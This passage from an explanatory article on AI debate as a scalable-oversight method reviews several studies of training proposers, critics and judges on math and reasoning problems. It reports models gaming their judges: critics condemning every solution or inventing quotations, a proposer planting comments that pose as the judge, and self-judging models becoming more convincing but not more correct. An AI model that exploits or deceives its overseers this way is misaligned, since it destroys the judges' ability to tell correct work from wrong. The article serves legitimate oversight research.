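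The team used problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a well-known set of competition math questions. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, played both the proposer and the critic. The main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, but in other runs the Qwen model was also the judge. The judge stayed fixed during training and had no access to the correct answers.

The team compared four ways to train the proposer:

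- The proposer earns its reward by getting the right answer. The team expected this to set the upper limit.
- The judge reads only the solution, as in consultancy. The team expected this to do worst.
- The judge reads the solution and one critique.
- The judge reads the solution, a critique, the proposer's rebuttal and a final statement from the critic.

The main measure was the proposer's accuracy on problems it hadn't trained on. The team also tracked how often the judge decided correctly and how often it rejected correct solutions.

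Accuracy rose in all four versions. With the Llama judge, accuracy for both kinds of debate fell between consultancy and training on right answers, as the team had hoped. With the Qwen judge, the four versions were hard to tell apart because that judge already recognized correct solutions almost perfectly before training.

The judge's decisions got worse over the same period. In the longer debates with the Llama judge, its accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

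The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, which left the proposer nothing to rebut, and then condemned it in the final statement. By contrast, the prover that Guan and Hou trained barely changed.

The gain over consultancy is tentative. The plotted results come from one random seed and one set of problems, and the team spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy ones. The critic's behavior is better established, since it appeared with both judges.

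### Why the solutions still improved

A judge who makes more mistakes can still train a better proposer, probably because the training method compared eight attempts at the same problem and subtracted their average reward from each. If the judge becomes equally harsh towards every solution, the subtraction cancels out the harshness.

The figures in this table are invented, but they show how the pattern could arise.

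| | Early in training | After the critic turns harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 30% |
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 65% | 5% |
| Right decisions, if 80% of solutions are correct | 79% | 43% |
| Advantage of a correct solution | 25 points | 25 points |

The last row is Youden's *J*, which here measures how much more reward the proposer can expect for a correct solution than for an incorrect one. It is the same in both columns, so the proposer has just as much reason to get the answer right in the second column, even though the judge is wrong far more often there.

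That protection disappears if the judge rejects everything, because *J* is then zero and the proposer learns nothing. The rules don't prevent the critic from getting the judge to do this, and the critic earns the same reward whether the rejected solution is correct or incorrect.

### Paying only for rejection

The critic's fixed verdict is as uninformative as always answering "yes". The critic gives it because it is rewarded only when the judge rejects the solution, so it would lose debates by admitting that a correct solution is correct. The same was true of the critic that told every proposer a step was missing.

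The team blamed this reward and the fact that the critic had the last word, and suggested a fix for each. The reward could include a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer shows that a criticism is spurious, and both sides could write their final statements at the same time so that neither has the last word. The team didn't know whether these fixes would make the protocol robust or only expose a series of subtler failures.

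A penalty works only if the judge can tell spurious criticism from genuine criticism. Suppose a spurious criticism raises the chance of rejection by 60 percentage points, and the proposer exposes it 20% of the time. The penalty must be worth more than 0.6/0.2, or three wins, to deter it. Now suppose a genuine criticism raises the chance of rejection by 45 points, but the judge mistakes it for a spurious one 15% of the time. A penalty worth more than 0.45/0.15, also three wins, deters genuine criticism too, so no penalty deters only spurious criticism. If the judge made that mistake only 5% of the time, any penalty between three and nine wins would work.

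But this judge already had trouble resisting spurious criticism. The penalty also gives the proposer a fixed response of its own, calling every criticism spurious. Demski's two-point penalty for refuted statements had a similar problem when honest statements also had convincing refutations.

Penalties can also unexpectedly make things worse. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from supplied documents, using rewards that imitated what automatic judges look for. A penalty on the answers' format, meant to prevent gaming, led the models to copy the documents almost word for word. The copying rate was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 with a cleaning step alone. The experiment didn't involve debate, but it is a good reason to test a penalty before trusting it.

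Simultaneous final statements would stop the critic from tailoring its last statement to the rebuttal. The critic could still agree at first and condemn the solution at the end, when the proposer can no longer respond. To prevent this, the protocol would also need to bar new objections from final statements. The critic would then have to attack in its first turn, which gives the proposer a chance to respond, but it would still have an incentive to attack correct solutions.

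### Assigning the critic a side at random

Another possible fix is to toss a coin before each debate to decide whether the critic attacks or defends the solution. None of the experiments in this section tested this.

A critic that is sometimes assigned to attack a solution and sometimes to defend it can still learn fixed responses. Condemning everything would fail whenever it had to defend, but the critic has to know its assignment, just as a copy of a debater has to see the "not" in a reversed question. It can therefore learn to condemn every solution when it attacks and praise every solution when it defends.

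Suppose that when the critic attacks, the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, as in the table, and that when the critic defends, it accepts 95% and 80%. Averaged over the two cases, the judge accepts 62.5% of correct solutions and 42.5% of incorrect ones. If 80% of solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy rises from 43% to 61.5%. But the gap between the two acceptance rates falls from 25 points to 20, so the proposer would be rewarded less for being correct.

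When the critic defends the solution, the debate also has no one looking for errors, because both AIs argue that the judge should accept it. This is the same as consultancy, except that two AIs argue for the answer instead of one. A third AI could attack the solution in those debates, but then every debate would include an AI that gains by condemning any solution it is given.

Random assignment makes more sense when there are two rival answers. Both sides can then say "my opponent is wrong", so neither gains much by repeating it, whereas a critic of a single solution has no rival who can make the same claim. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes debaters trained on reading questions with two possible answers, and each debater had to argue for the wrong one half the time. Judges became more accurate when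 the debaters had trained to win, but not when consultants had trained to persuade.

The protocol could instead let the critic choose its side, as Elasky and colleagues did with models they did not train further. Whether a critic would keep choosing honestly depends on its reward, and there is now some evidence about that.

### Limiting what the critic can write

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported using debate to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic and 77.3% for training on the right answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

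Without a critic, the proposer learned to add comments to its solutions that posed as the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When a critic was present, the proposer didn't develop this habit, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

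The critic became more hostile, even though its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and said misleading the judge would be a failure. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Kenton and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, and the critic ended up behaving the same way under both prompts. The freedom to agree that helped Elasky and colleagues' critics may therefore disappear once training rewards only rejection.

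Rewards can also override bad instructions. When the proposer was prompted to give wrong answers, training brought its accuracy back to roughly the usual peak. This was a mild test because the model had only been instructed to mislead and had not learned to do so as a habit.

The result depended on a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words for each critique, with a penalty for exceeding it. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues add in their post about the work that accuracy collapsed in those runs. They had to choose the limit carefully, because a critic limited to very few words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

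This makes the two training experiments more consistent than their main results suggest. In the MATH experiment, a debater could write up to 768 tokens in a turn (very roughly 550 words), and its critic exploited the judge. Google DeepMind saw a similar failure until it restricted the critic. Kenton and colleagues now expect debate training with current models to produce critics that exploit the judge by default, unless the rules restrict the players.

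They suggest that problem difficulty also contributed to the difference. The Qwen model had already nearly mastered the MATH problems, so the other team weakened it by limiting how much it could reason. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems that left more room for improvement in both solving and criticizing. The critic therefore had more real mistakes to find and could rely less on invented ones.

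The two teams also measured the judge differently, so a judge could look fairly stable on one measure and much worse on the other. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the invented example above, the coefficient falls only from 0.28 to 0.23, while the share of right decisions drops from 79% to 43%.

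A rebuttal from the proposer helped when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then started inventing quotations, and the judge often believed them. Adding a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and brought its accuracy close to the normal judge's accuracy with a single critique. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

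The longer debates in the MATH experiment also had a rebuttal, but the critic spoke after it, whereas the proposer spoke last in Google DeepMind's version. The order may explain part of the difference, although the models and problems also differed. Speaking last didn't make the proposer more honest, and its rebuttals became aggressive too.

One possible remedy is to reward the critic for giving the correct verdict, which requires someone to know the right answers. Kenton and colleagues tested this with the proposer fixed, and the critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect quite well. When it was rewarded only for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or changed its verdict too rarely.

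Another advantage of fixed responses in training is that they work on almost any problem. Kenton and colleagues repeated some runs with a fifth of the data. Training on right answers produced much larger gains on the training problems than on new ones, but the gap was smaller when they trained on the judge's decisions. The researchers suggest that a judge's mistakes are similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a debater could learn a trick from a few problems and use it on all the others.

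In their post, Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because they keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment. They compare the critic to a determined defense lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Accepting lies is reasonable as long as they make the proposer's answers better. But Kenton and colleagues were unhappy with the tactics the critic had learned, which included bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution.

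### Testing debate without training

Training runs are expensive and change both debaters at once, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. In July 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling instead of training. In this method, a model writes many answers and the experimenters favor those that the judge scores highly, without changing the model.

For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker Qwen model then estimated the chance that the solution was correct after reading each transcript. If *N* solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (*N*), drawing *n* of them at random and keeping the best selects the one with rank *r* with probability

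(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With 50 solutions, the judge's favorite comes up 2% of the time when *n* is 1 and about 18% when *n* is 10. Raising *n* therefore imitates stronger training towards the judge's preferences. The experimenters can also select for better critiques but not better solutions, or the reverse, to see whether each side's improvement matters.

The main experiments used 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. Choosing the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy on the programming problems but raised it by about 20 percentage points on the visual puzzles. Adding a critic reversed the fall in programming. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on the proofs. Letting the proposer think for longer without a debate did not match these gains on programming and puzzles, but it worked better on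 the proofs.

Choosing the most persuasive critiques did not measurably improve accuracy. A follow-up analysis found that most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques. With so few problems, a small benefit from stronger critics could have gone undetected.

These critics were told never to concede, so they too argued against every solution. They still helped, because their reasons differed from one solution to the next. A critic that always objects is useless only if it also gives the same reasons every time, or if the judge is swayed by the verdict alone.

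One example also shows how easily a reason can mislead a judge. A program used a wrong formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point in a network. When the critic failed to find a counterexample, the judge put the chance that the program was right at 59%. When the critic claimed in another critique to have found one, the chance fell to about zero. The counterexample was three points in a row, with the walk starting in the middle. The formula gives 6 steps, and the critic said the right answer was 4. It is 5, because the first step reaches one end and the walk then needs four more on average to reach the other. The judge was right to reject the program, but the same kind of error might have persuaded it just as easily to reject a correct one.

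Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic provided most of debate's benefit, but in preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment's use of best-of-N sampling may explain the disagreement. This method picks answers to one problem at a time, whereas a proposer in training can learn a trick that gets past a critic that never adapts and use it across many problems. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit and plans to compare its method with full training runs.

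### A judge with no opponent to listen to

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied training without a critic. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

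Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, it was right about 84% of the time, and the judge's acceptance rate was only 9 points higher than that. The difference can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is nearly always right has few chances to fool its judge. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, the difference didn't grow.

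Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou had models from three families judge the same answers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved it. The panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou used the panel's approval as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge not used in training was also fooled more often.

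A judge told to recompute the answer accepted 72% of the wrong answers, apparently because it was following what it had read. When the judge had to write down its own answer before considering the model's, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could still see the model's answer.

The always-critical critic exploits the same weakness in the other direction, so committing to an answer first might also help a judge resist it. But a judge that accepts only solutions matching its own answer will reject a correct solution whenever it gets the problem wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite would reject about a third of correct solutions, assuming it is as accurate on the problems the proposer solves as it is overall. On programming problems, Zhou found that committing first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Committing first helps least on questions the judge can't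 answer alone, which are the questions debate is meant for.

### Asking the debaters to agree

Another way to discourage constant attacks is to stop asking the AIs to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method from human mediation. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then reads the discussion and chooses an answer.

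The researchers used difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two models had disagreed and exactly one was right. Averaged over three sets of questions, two pairs of models and two weak judges, the judges' accuracy was:

| Protocol | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

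Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations. The gain averaged 21.3 points for one pair of models and 4.3 points for the other. For the second pair, two separate consultants did better than either method. Stronger judges also did slightly better with debate, probably because they could follow the arguments themselves.

The 62.1% accuracy after discussion depended more on the models than on the judges. When the models agreed, a judge adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on how often they agreed on the correct answer. The better model in each pair had started with the correct answer 64.6% of the time on average. Always trusting that model would have been slightly more accurate than the discussion, though a judge may not know which model is better. Debate's 49.2% accuracy was about the same as choosing between the two answers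 at random.

Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for cases where the models settle on the wrong answer. GPT-4o changed its answer in about 86% of its recorded decisions, often giving up a correct one. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern among AI judges deliberating in groups of identical models. Minorities with the right answer switched more often than minorities with the wrong answer, though the reverse was true in groups of different models.

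The comparison assumes that both models honestly try to find the truth, and neither was trained on the outcome. If developers rewarded the models whenever the judge accepted their answer, agreeing at once would be the easiest way to earn the reward. Two copies of a model could learn to do that without examining the crux, much as B and B* could pass every agreement test by saying "yes". A critic rewarded for attacking would at least have a reason to challenge such an agreement.
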